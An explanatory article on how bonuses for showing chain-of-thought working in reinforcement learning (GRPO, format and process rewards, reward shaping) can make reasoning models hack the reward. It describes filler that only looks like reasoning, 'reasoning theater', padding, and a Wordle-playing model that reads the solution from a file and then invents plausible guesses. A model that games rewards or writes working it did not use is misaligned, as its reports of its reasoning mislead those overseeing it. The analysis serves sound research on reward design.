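# How rewarding shown working changes what a reasoning model learns

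## How reasoning models are rewarded, and what counts as showing working

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. The first prominent examples were OpenAI's o1 (2024) and R1 (January 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and most large developers have since built similar models. Researchers call the intermediate text the chain of thought, which a schoolteacher would call the working.

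Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the simplest case, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right. Many developers also reward the working, for example with a bonus for setting it out between tags, a target for its length, or a score for each step. Rewarding the working may teach a model to reason better, but it may also teach the model to produce more text that only looks like reasoning. That text takes computing time and can mislead anyone who reads it to find out how the model got its answer.

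### One training step

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model is called a policy because it is a rule for choosing what to write next. Since the choice is random, the same prompt can produce different responses, and training uses the differences between them.

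Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the procedure as a cycle of sampling several answers to several questions, adjusting the model to make the correct ones more likely, and repeating with the same questions. A run can revisit the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times.

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, which is 408, and the policy writes four responses. The first splits the product into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, adds the parts and answers 408. The second answers 408 without showing any working. The third splits the product the same way but miscalculates 17 × 4 as 58 and answers 398. The fourth answers 398 without showing any working.

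The reward rule assigns each response a number. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so both responses that end in 408 get 1 and both that end in 398 get 0. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of the primes below 20. A short program extracts the boxed 77 from the response and checks it, "regardless of how the model arrived at it".

A score of 1 means little on a problem that every response solves, so training compares each response with the others to the same prompt. The result of that comparison is the response's advantage, and it sets the direction and strength of the update. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's paper on a model for mathematics, introduced the algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which computes the advantage like this:

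$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. The mean reward of all the responses to the prompt is $\bar r$, and $s_r$ is the standard deviation (std) of those rewards, which measures how widely they spread around their mean. In the example, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each 408 has an advantage of +1 and each 398 has an advantage of −1. The update raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the tokens in those with a negative advantage. To prevent abrupt changes to the policy, the algorithm clips large changes in probability and applies a penalty that keeps the policy near a reference copy of itself.

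The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 responses per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) drew 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or 512 per training step.

Under an outcome reward, every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a useful line, a pointless aside or the final answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the main problem, since one reward at the end has to supervise many tokens. The two correct responses to 17 × 24 also get the same reward, whether or not they show working. An outcome reward favours working only indirectly, on problems where responses that show it are right more often.

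### Adding a bonus for the working

A working bonus is any extra reward for the working itself. A designer can add it to every response that shows working, or gate it so that only those with a correct answer receive it. With a bonus of 0.2, the four responses score as follows.

| Response to 17 × 24 | Outcome reward only | With added bonus | With gated bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408, with working | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
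| 408, no working | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 398, with working | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 398, no working | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both bonuses put the worked 408 ahead of the bare one. Only the added bonus also lifts the worked 398 above the bare 398, and on a problem that the model never solves, that difference is all the training has to go on. (GRPO divides by the spread of the group, so the push can be much larger than 0.2 suggests.)

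Some designers reward wrong answers to teach a model the required format. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, trained models that call a search engine while reasoning. Format matters there because a query with malformed tags never reaches the search engine. Their rule gives 1 to a correct answer in the right format, 1 − λ to a correct answer in the wrong format, λ to a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise. They set λ at 0.2 or 0.4 depending on the size of the model. This is the added bonus again, except that a correct answer is worth 1 − λ before the bonus. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CAS*, use the same scheme for another search agent, with a bonus of 0.2, but also give 0.1 to a badly formatted wrong answer if it is inside answer tags. They intend the credit for wrong answers to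 guide the model towards the format, and the deduction for badly formatted correct answers to stop the model from exploiting the rule.

Some rules instead make the reward for a correct answer depend on the format. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a rule that gives 0.1 for correct tags and a further 1 for the correct answer, but only if the tags are right. Under this rule, the correct answer 408 would score 0 without tags, while the wrong answer 398 would score 0.1 in proper tags. The format bonus of 0.2 isn't standard either. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports bonuses of 0.1, 0.5 and 5 for different models and tasks. The bonus of 5 was for a small Gemma 4 model, whose training risked collapse without a high formatting reward.

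All of these rules leave room for reward hacking, which means scoring well under the reward rule while failing at what its designer wanted. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) sorted examples from eleven public datasets into six kinds. In one kind, output style gaming, a model raises its score through formatting, keywords or length without improving the substance.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking using a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, and a proxy, which is the reward that training increases. The pair is hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot values three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning just the attic therefore scores higher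 on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

The added bonus of 0.2 fails the same test if the designer wants correct answers. Under the rule, a policy that never shows working and gets 10% of problems right averages 0.1, while a policy that always shows working and gets none right averages 0.2. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that each extra term in a reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

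### What a designer can pay for

Layout is the easiest thing to reward, because a few lines of code can check whether the right tags are present, but the check also breaks easily. In a discussion thread titled *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models*, contributors to Open R1, a project to reproduce DeepSeek R1 in the open, worked out why their format reward was unlikely to trigger. The prompt template had already supplied the opening tag, and the rule checked only what the model wrote after it, so a model could have set out its working perfectly and received no format reward.

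Length is nearly as easy to check, since a program only has to count tokens. A designer can reward either longer or shorter responses. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) uses layout and length instead of a check against the correct answer.

A process reward scores every step of the working, usually with a second model trained for the purpose. In the slip above, 17 × 20 = 340 should get a good score and 17 × 4 = 58 a bad one. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that uses these scores, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later one. The labels needed to train the scoring model are expensive when people write them, so some designers instead sample many continuations from a step and count how many reach the right answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) traces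 this method through a long line of work. A continuation can still reach the right answer through invalid reasoning, so the count is a noisy measure of whether the step was sound.

A designer can also have another language model grade the response as a whole, often against a written list of criteria. The grader can judge qualities that pattern matching can't capture, but the criteria are written in ordinary language, which is imprecise. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term "linguistic reward hacking" for responses that meet the wording of a criterion but not its meaning, for instance by padding an answer so that it counts as complete. *RLAR* (2026) found that models trained on the grades of a GPT-5 judge wrote responses 30% longer than models trained partly on rule-based rewards.

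The least common type of reward measures whether the answer depends on the working at all. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut the working off at successive points, make the model answer from what remains, and measure how far the probability of its original answer shifts. They call the average shift causal importance, and also tried it as a reward. *CRoS* (2026) argues that cutting text removes information as well as reasoning, so a model can score well by writing very little. Its models wrote 350 and 316 tokens on average under two rewards of this type, compared with 1,890 under an outcome reward.

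### Working before the answer, explanation after it

A model writes from left to right, and each token can depend only on the text before it, so working can shape the answer only if it comes first. If a response opens with 408 and then shows that 340 + 68 = 408, the arithmetic is correct and a reader can check it, but it played no part in producing the number. A reward rule can require the working to come before the answer, as the usual tag format does.

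A model that writes its working before its answer may not have used that working. On some tasks, Yu and colleagues could cut the working short and the model's answer stayed essentially the same, which suggests that the model had settled on the answer before the working began. *Drop the Act* (2026) describes a milder form, in which a model can already give its eventual answer partway through the working but continues to derive it. The paper calls the surplus text reasoning theater. Quan and colleagues give a starker example, in which a model playing the word game Wordle reads the solution from a file and then invents plausible guesses leading up to it.

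Yu and colleagues distinguish two properties that good working should have, and a response can have either without the other. The answer should depend on the working, which causal importance measures. The working should also be complete enough for someone else to reach the answer from it, which they call sufficiency. To test sufficiency, they delete the answer from the working and give the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. The working passes if the second model gives the same answer both times. For 17 × 24, "340 + 68" would pass, but "multiply the parts and add them" would not. They point out that the test is lenient, because working can pass with steps missing.

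A designer who adds a bonus for showing working presumably wants reasoning that helps the model get the answer right and that a person can check. But the reward is based only on the text the model writes. Even the answer is checked as text. *RLAR* reports three trained models that scored 0.00 on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, because they put their answers in a box when the instructions asked for four hash signs. A second reader can judge from the text whether the working is complete, but not whether the model relied on it. Testing that requires running the model again with the working changed. It is therefore an open question what a model learns when training rewards the working that appears in the text.

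### What each kind of evidence can establish

Mathematics can settle which way a given rule pushes the policy and whether a loophole exists. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies that may choose at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless one is constant or the two rank every policy alike. The proof doesn't show whether training will find the loophole, and they describe their definition as conservative. Controlled runs give more direct evidence of what training does. A researcher trains the same model twice on the same problems, changes only the bonus, and can attribute the difference to the bonus, at least for that model and task. The result may not hold in another set-up, because the effect of a reward also depends on the algorithm, the data and how responses are sampled. Pan and colleagues warn that reported gains are often difficult to interpret and even harder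 to reproduce. Developers' reports cover models far larger than most academics can train, and they sometimes describe failures that nobody had thought to test for. But developers often change the data, the reward and the model together, and outsiders can seldom rerun the training, so these reports are better evidence that something happened than of why it happened.

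## What the mathematics of the reward predicts

Suppose a model can respond to a certain kind of problem in three ways. It can answer directly and be right 70% of the time. It can work the problem out, but it then makes enough mistakes to be right only 65% of the time. Or it can write filler, which looks like working but has no effect on the answer, so it is again right 70% of the time. The reward rule gives 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.2 for any response that passes a check for working, and filler passes this check.

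| Behaviour | Outcome reward only | With added bonus | With gated bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Real working | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Filler, then answer | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

These are average rewards. The added bonus raises the average by 0.2, whatever the accuracy. The gated bonus is given only for a correct answer, so the average reward becomes 1.2 times the accuracy. Without a bonus, real working earns the least. With either bonus, it earns more than the direct answer, even though it is five percentage points less accurate, and filler earns the most.

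### When a bonus reverses the ranking

Let $p_d$ be the accuracy of the direct answer, $p_w$ the accuracy of real working, and $b$ the bonus. Real working overtakes the direct answer when

$$p_w + b > p_d \;\;\text{(added)} \qquad\qquad p_w(1+b) > p_d \;\;\text{(gated)}$$

An added bonus therefore reverses the ranking once it exceeds $p_d - p_w$, which is 0.05 here. A gated bonus has to exceed $(p_d - p_w)/p_w$, or about 0.077. The two thresholds are close on problems that the model usually solves, but far apart on hard ones. If the direct answer is right 10% of the time and working 5%, the threshold is still 0.05 for an added bonus but 1 for a gated one. On those problems, an added bonus of 0.2 would favor working even though it halves the model's accuracy, while a gated bonus of 0.2 would still favor the direct answer.

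The same algebra limits how far a bonus can lower accuracy. Let $p^*$ be the best accuracy the model can reach by any behaviour. The behaviour that reaches it earns a reward of at least $p^*$, so the behaviour with the highest reward must earn at least $p^*$ too. Under a gated bonus, a behaviour with accuracy $p$ earns at most $p(1+b)$, so the highest-reward behaviour has an accuracy of at least $p^*/(1+b)$, which is five-sixths of the best possible when $b$ is 0.2. Under an added bonus, a behaviour with accuracy $p$ can earn $p+b$, so the accuracy is only guaranteed to be at least $p^*-b$. When $b$ is 0.2, this guarantees nothing on a problem where the best possible accuracy is 15%, and when $b$ is 1 or more, it guarantees nothing on any problem.

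Gating the bonus does not stop the reward from favouring filler over real working. Both pass the check, so an added bonus gives each the same 0.2, and filler leads by the difference in accuracy, 0.05. A gated bonus multiplies that difference by 1.2, which widens the lead to 0.06. Changing the size of the bonus never puts real working ahead. Real working would lead only if it were more accurate than filler, and then the outcome reward alone would already favour it.

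Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe a more general form of gating, in which one reward counts only if another reaches a threshold. They recommend it because they found that a model tends to maximise whichever reward is easier, regardless of the weights. Satisfying a format check is usually far easier than solving a hard problem.

Multiplying two scores is a stricter kind of gate. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a score for quality by a score for how much a response differs from the others, because adding two scores on different scales can lead the model to favour one. Multiplying correctness by a yes-or-no check for working would give an average reward of 0 for the direct answer, 0.65 for real working and 0.70 for filler. Wrong answers would earn nothing, as with an ordinary gate, but the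 guarantee on accuracy would no longer hold, because working that is right 1% of the time would outscore a direct answer that is right 70% of the time.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Long before reasoning models, researchers training robots and game-playing programs added small rewards along the way to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which extra rewards can be added without changing what behavior is optimal. Its setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each move. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is choosing the next token.

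The theorem concerns an extra reward $F$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. It has to take the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. If $F$ has this form, the policies that are optimal with the extra reward are exactly those that are optimal without it. There is one further condition when $\gamma$ equals 1, as it usually does for language models: every episode must end in the same absorbing state, whose potential one can set to zero. (*Inverse RL*, a set of notes that covers the theorem, writes this as a condition on every state except one, $s_0$.)

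*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that an extra reward of any other form may change the best policy, unless one assumes something more about the task. Such a reward can still be harmless on a given task. For example, if real working were right 75% of the time, it would be better than the direct answer with or without the bonus of 0.2. A later paper, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022), extends the result by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

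The proof of safety is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Take $\gamma = 1$ and let the potential be the chance that the model will finish with the right answer from where it is. For 17 × 24, suppose that this chance is 0.70 at the start, 0.80 after the line 17 × 20 = 340, and 0.95 after 17 × 4 = 68. The potential drops to 0 when the response ends. The extra rewards are +0.10, +0.15 and −0.95, which add up to −0.70. Now suppose that the model writes 17 × 4 = 58 instead, and its chance falls to 0.05. The extra rewards are +0.10, −0.75 and −0.05, which also add up to −0.70. In general,

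$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

so the total depends only on where the response starts and ends. All responses to one prompt start from the same state and finish at a potential of zero, and all of them receive the same total, however many steps they take.

The extra rewards are useful because of where they fall. The line containing the slip gets −0.75, whereas an outcome reward would give the whole response a single 0. This helps only algorithms that can give different tokens different credit. If a designer added the total to each response's reward, GRPO would subtract it with the group mean, leaving the advantages unchanged. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved something similar for older algorithms that keep a running estimate of each action's value. A learner that receives potential-based rewards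 makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with its estimates set from the potential. Such shaping improves the learner's starting estimates without changing its objective.

A flat reward for each step doesn't cancel out. If a correct answer receives 1 and each step adds 0.05, a correct answer in two steps receives 1.10, while a wrong answer in 23 steps receives 1.15. The model can also collect more by splitting one step into two. In an early example of this problem, a simulated cyclist rewarded for progress towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. Under a potential-based reward, the cyclist would have lost as much by riding away from the goal as it gained by riding back. The same reasoning supports rewarding the change in a step's score instead of the score itself.

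Under the theorem, an extra reward of the safe form can help a model discover that showing working helps, if it does. It can't make working worthwhile on problems where the direct answer is more accurate, since that would change the best policy. A bonus of 0.2 for showing working can change the best policy in this way, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

The shaping theorem guarantees only that the best policies remain the best. Skalse and colleagues' test for hackability is stricter, because a proxy fails if it reverses the order of even one pair of policies. Adding rewards built from a potential still passes this test, because it shifts every policy's average reward by the same amount.

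The added bonus fails because it can score a less accurate policy above a more accurate one, though comparing only a few behaviours can hide this. Suppose the true reward is accuracy, and the model can give a direct answer (accuracy 0.70, proxy score 0.70), filler (0.70 and 0.90), or a wrong answer without working (0 and 0). The proxy doesn't reverse the order of any pair of these, because filler beats the direct answer on the proxy but only ties with it on accuracy. But a language model samples its responses, so it can also mix behaviours. A policy that writes filler 90% of the time and a wrong answer without working 10% of the time has an accuracy of 0.63 and a proxy score of 0.81, so it scores higher than the direct answer on the proxy despite being less accurate. The gated bonus fails in the same way, since it gives the mixture 0.756 and the direct answer 0.70.

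Because of such mixtures, Skalse and colleagues' result leaves only trivial exceptions when policies may choose at random. A mixture's average reward is the weighted average of its parts' average rewards, so if a proxy changes the relative size of the gaps between behaviours, some pair of mixtures will reverse their order. They also prove that less trivial unhackable pairs always exist for a finite set of policies, such as the three behaviours above before mixing.

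Hackability is a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't distinguish a large loss of accuracy from a small one. The gated bonus is hackable, but the policy that maximises it still achieves at least five-sixths of the best possible accuracy. That limit is more useful to a designer choosing between two imperfect rules than knowing that both are hackable.

### How group normalisation enlarges a small bonus

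The calculations so far use average rewards, where a bonus of 0.1 counts a tenth as much as a correct answer. GRPO doesn't preserve that proportion, because it divides by the spread of the rewards within each group.

If all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong, but two show working and earn a bonus of 0.1, the mean reward is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.043. The two responses with working get an advantage of 1.73, and the other six get −0.58. If there is no bonus and two of the eight responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, but the advantages are the same. The update therefore pushes the model towards wrong answers with working as strongly as it would push it towards correct answers.

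More generally, if a share $q$ of an otherwise tied group earns the bonus, the advantages are

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}} \;\;\text{with the bonus} \qquad\qquad -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}} \;\;\text{without it}$$

The size of the bonus appears in neither expression. What matters is how rare the behaviour is. A single response with working in a tied group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87. (Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses. It turns 1.73 and −0.58 into 1.62 and −0.54 but leaves the argument intact.)

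Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the same cancellation for rewards of any shape. They train small models without reference answers, so they treat the most common answer in each group as correct. A response earns 1 if it gives that answer and −1 otherwise. Each response that earns 1 also gets an adjustment $\lambda b_i$, computed from how confident the model was as it wrote. They set $\lambda$ to 0.1 and keep $b_i$ between −0.5 and 0.5, so the adjustment changes the reward by at most 0.05, and responses that give the most common answer always score higher than those that don't.

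If the whole group agrees, every reward is $1+\lambda b_i$. Subtracting the mean leaves $\lambda(b_i-\bar b)$, where $\bar b$ is the average of the $b_i$. The standard deviation of the rewards is $\lambda s_b$, where $s_b$ is the standard deviation of the $b_i$. The program also adds a tiny constant, $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, to avoid dividing by zero. Once one divides top and bottom by $\lambda$, the advantage is

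$$A_i = \frac{b_i-\bar b}{s_b+\epsilon/\lambda}$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ remains only in $\epsilon/\lambda$, which is 0.00001 here and makes no practical difference unless the $b_i$ are almost identical. Halving $\lambda$ to weaken the adjustment would therefore change almost nothing. Without the adjustment, a unanimous group would have no effect on the model, since all its advantages would be zero. Gwak and Ritter point out that a unanimous group may be wrong.

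They therefore ran a control, replacing the adjustment with random numbers, to test whether breaking the ties in these groups could by itself explain their results. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 25.5% with no adjustment, 26.0% with random numbers and 27.6% with the better of their two measures. The confidence interval for that measure's lead over the random control just included zero, so the experiment doesn't clearly separate the two explanations. Random numbers are also a milder disturbance than a bonus for visible working, because they favour different responses each time and largely cancel out over many groups, while the bonus pushes in the same direction in every group.

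When outcomes in a group vary, the bonus is small again. Suppose four responses are right and four are wrong, and half of each kind show working and earn a bonus of 0.1.

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with working | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| Right, no working | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Wrong, with working | 0.1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, no working | 0 | −1.09 |

Being right raises the advantage by 1.99 and showing working raises it by 0.20, so the bonus has a tenth of the weight of correctness, as the designer intended. Gwak and Ritter argue more generally that, in a mixed group, the denominator also includes the spread in correctness, so $\lambda$ doesn't cancel.

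The effective strength of a bonus therefore varies between prompts. It is weak where the model sometimes succeeds and at full strength where the model always fails or always succeeds. A gate removes the problem on prompts the model always fails, because all the rewards are then zero. On prompts the model always solves, only the gated bonus makes the rewards differ, and it rewards filler as much as real working.

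Hard problems are a danger even without division by the spread. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a rule that gives $\alpha$ for a correct answer, $\beta$ for a wrong answer in the required format, and $\gamma$ for anything else, assuming that a correct answer is always in the format. It shows that the update to the working has two parts. One pulls the model towards working that leads to correct answers, with weight $(\alpha-\beta)$ times the probability of a correct answer. The other pulls it towards working that leads to well-formatted answers, with weight $(\beta-\gamma)$ times the probability of the right format.

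Set $\alpha$ to 1.2, $\beta$ to 0.2 and $\gamma$ to 0, and suppose that half of all responses are in the right format. On a problem that the model solves 40% of the time, the weights are 0.40 for correctness and 0.10 for format. On one that it solves 2% of the time, they are 0.02 and 0.10, so the format has five times the weight. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model will tend to hack the reward on problems that are hard to solve but easy to format. (The weights are only a rough guide to the size of the update. Once every response is in the right format, the format part of the update vanishes, since there is nothing left to tell apart.)

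Zhou and colleagues show that giving well-formatted wrong answers a negative score does not by itself change this, because only the gaps between the three scores affect the update. Rewards of 0.2, −0.8 and −1, for example, produce the same update as 1.2, 0.2 and 0.

### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO adds up the rewards for each response before normalising them, so different combinations of rewards can produce the same normalised values. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, so each response totals 0, 1 or 2. Their alternative, GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation), normalises each reward within the group before adding the results.

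| Total rewards of the two responses | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

Under GRPO, a response that earns both rewards gains no more advantage over one that earns neither than a response that earns only one reward does, whereas under GDPO it gains twice as much. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow as the designer adds more rewards.

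For a working bonus, the more important difference is where the weight goes. In GDPO the designer's weights multiply rewards that the algorithm has already normalised:

$$A_i = w_1\,\frac{r_{1,i}-\text{mean}(r_1)}{\text{std}(r_1)} + w_2\,\frac{r_{2,i}-\text{mean}(r_2)}{\text{std}(r_2)}$$

In the example of the eight wrong answers, $r_1$ is correctness and $r_2$ is working, which has a weight of 0.1. All eight are equally wrong, so correctness contributes nothing. Working contributes 0.1 times 1.73 or 0.1 times −0.58, which gives advantages of 0.17 and −0.06, so the weight no longer cancels. The final step rescales all the prompts in the batch together, so this group still has only a modest influence relative to the others.

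This only works if the 0.1 is a weight. If a designer keeps the old rule, with a reward of 0.1 for working and a weight of 1, the division cancels the 0.1 in every group instead of only in tied ones. In the group with four right and four wrong answers, working would then count as much as correctness and have ten times the influence it has under GRPO.

Separate normalisation also distinguishes fewer cases than Liu and colleagues suggest. In their example, two of three responses earn only one reward and the third earns only the other. All three total 1, so GRPO gives them no advantage, and Liu and colleagues state that GDPO would. With equal weights, however, the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and add up to zero. This happens whenever the responses that show working are exactly the ones that are wrong. GDPO then gives every response zero advantage unless the designer has weighted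 correctness more heavily.

A simpler remedy is to subtract the mean and skip the division. The eight wrong answers then get advantages of either 0.075 or −0.025, and the bonus stays as small as the designer made it. Li and colleagues leave out the division because it amplifies noise when rewards take many values. But a bonus that stays small may be too weak to teach the model anything. In Liu and colleagues' runs on calling software tools, the version without the division never learned the required format.

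Subtracting the group's mean reward normally leaves the average update unchanged, because the other responses' rewards don't depend on the response being scored. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that this no longer holds when a response's reward depends on the rest of its group. Its examples include win rates within the group, which always add up to the same total, so no change in the policy can raise the average. GRPO nevertheless multiplies the push from such a reward by $K/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of responses, which doubles it in a group of two. A bonus for being shorter than the other responses in the group would be a reward of this kind. It would keep making the model's responses shorter without raising their average reward.

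### Dividing by length

GRPO's original formula also distorts the updates by averaging over the tokens of each response. If a response has advantage $A$ and is $L$ tokens long, each token gets a weight of $A/L$, whereas the gradient of the expected reward gives every token the full weight $A$.

A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets −0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, and −0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long. Padding a wrong answer therefore weakens the penalty on each token. Among correct answers, shorter ones get more reinforcement per token. Zichen Liu and colleagues pointed out this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025).

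The bias interacts with a bonus for showing working. Suppose the four responses to 17 × 24 from the first example are scored with a bonus of 0.2 for working, and that a response with working is 40 tokens long and a bare answer is 4.

| Response to 17 × 24 | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|
| 408, with working | 1.18 | 0.029 |
| 408, no working | 0.78 | 0.196 |
| 398, with working | −0.78 | −0.020 |
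| 398, no working | −1.18 | −0.294 |

Among the wrong answers, the bonus and the division by length both favor the worked answer. Each token of the bare 398 gets a penalty 15 times as large as each token of the worked one, with a factor of 1.5 from the bonus and 10 from the length. Among the correct answers, the bonus favors the worked 408, but the division by length outweighs it, and each token of the bare 408 gets nearly seven times as much reinforcement. If a designer added the bonus to encourage working, most of its effect would be on wrong answers.

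Li and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, 88 in this example, instead of by the length of each response. Tokens in responses with equal advantages then get equal weights. Measuring how a bonus for shown working affects response length requires knowing which average the program uses, because dividing by each response's length can lengthen wrong answers even without a bonus.

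### What the model samples

Advantages give the direction of an update, but how far the model moves also depends on the network's gradients, the clipping of large changes and the penalty for straying from the reference model, as Gwak and Ritter note. The network also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit it learns on problems it can't solve may spread to problems it can.

The accuracies in the opening example won't stay fixed either, because training is supposed to improve the working. If practice raised its accuracy from 65% to 75%, real working would earn 0.95 under the added bonus and 0.90 under the gated one, more than filler in both cases. The best argument for a bonus that looks harmful at first is that it may keep the model practising a skill before that skill increases its reward. The algebra gives the rewards before and after the improvement, but it doesn't show whether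 the improvement will happen.

Most importantly, training can only reinforce what the model already writes. In Zhou and colleagues' formulas for a reward of 0 or 1, the update pulls the model towards a new distribution over working, in which the probability of each piece of working is proportional to its current probability times its chance of leading to a correct answer. Working with a probability of zero stays at zero, however good it would be. Working that the model produces once in 100 responses appears in only about 15% of groups of 16, and no bonus can reinforce it in the other groups.

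Starting frequencies can even outweigh the ranking of the rewards. Suppose that the model answers directly 90% of the time, does real working 9% of the time and writes filler 1% of the time. With the added bonus, its average reward is about 0.716. In the simplest model of learning, each behaviour has one adjustable score, a higher score makes the behaviour more likely, and the expected change in the score is proportional to

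$$\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $\pi_i$ is how often the behaviour occurs, $r_i$ is its average reward and $\bar r$ is the overall average. For real working this is 0.09 × (0.85 − 0.716), or about 0.012. For filler it is 0.01 × (0.90 − 0.716), or about 0.002. Real working initially gains more than six times as fast, although filler earns more. Filler would win eventually if the accuracies never changed, but the run might end before then. If the model instead starts with 9% filler and 1% real working, filler gains about 12 times as fast from the first step.

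## Experiments that reward the format of the working

The simplest test of a format reward is to train one model with it and another without it. Three groups have done this. Two found that the reward improved accuracy, and one found that it lowered accuracy by about a third.

### Three comparisons

In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching their own memory. The model writes out its reasoning, writes a search query, then writes the search results itself, and repeats this until it answers. Each part goes inside its own tags. They used Jin and colleagues' reward rule for search agents with λ set to 0.1, so the right format adds 0.1 to the reward whether or not the answer is correct.

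Their format check is all or nothing. The response has to start with thinking and end with an answer, results have to follow every search, and no pair of tags may be empty. The code also rejects placeholder phrases such as "your thoughts", presumably because a model could fill the tags with them and still get the reward.

When Fan and colleagues removed the format reward, scores fell on all six sets of questions and responses grew much longer. They show the size of the drop only in a chart. With the format reward, the smaller model answered 35.2% of questions correctly on average and the larger one 43.1%.

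Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *MEM1*. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to answer two questions at once by searching a copy of Wikipedia. After each search, the agent rewrote its summary of the information gathered so far and the program deleted the earlier text, so the agent's working was also its memory. Each correct answer earned 1 point, for a maximum of 2. In the version with a format reward, an agent that misused the tags lost its turn and received −1.

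The penalty made the agent learn faster at first, but it ended with an average score of 0.466 (23% of the questions), compared with 0.709 (35%) without the penalty. The penalised agent also wrote less. Its longest context averaged 515 tokens, and the other agent's averaged 640.

Even without the penalty, a response earned 0 if its tags didn't match or it gave the wrong number of answers, so the experiment compares earning nothing for bad formatting with losing a further point. The test scores follow the same rule, which should have favoured the agent with more training in the format, but that agent still did worse.

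Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, used format rewards to keep a model's responses varied. Accuracy often collapses during long training runs with a single fixed prompt, and in their comparison runs it did so after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps. They therefore drew the prompt for each problem at random from 13 templates. Some call for reasoning inside tags, some leave the layout free, and some call for a separate section that checks the solution. Under most templates that require tags, a response earns a quarter of a point for each required tag that appears exactly once, in any order. Under templates with no required layout, every response gets a reward of 1, which has no effect once GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

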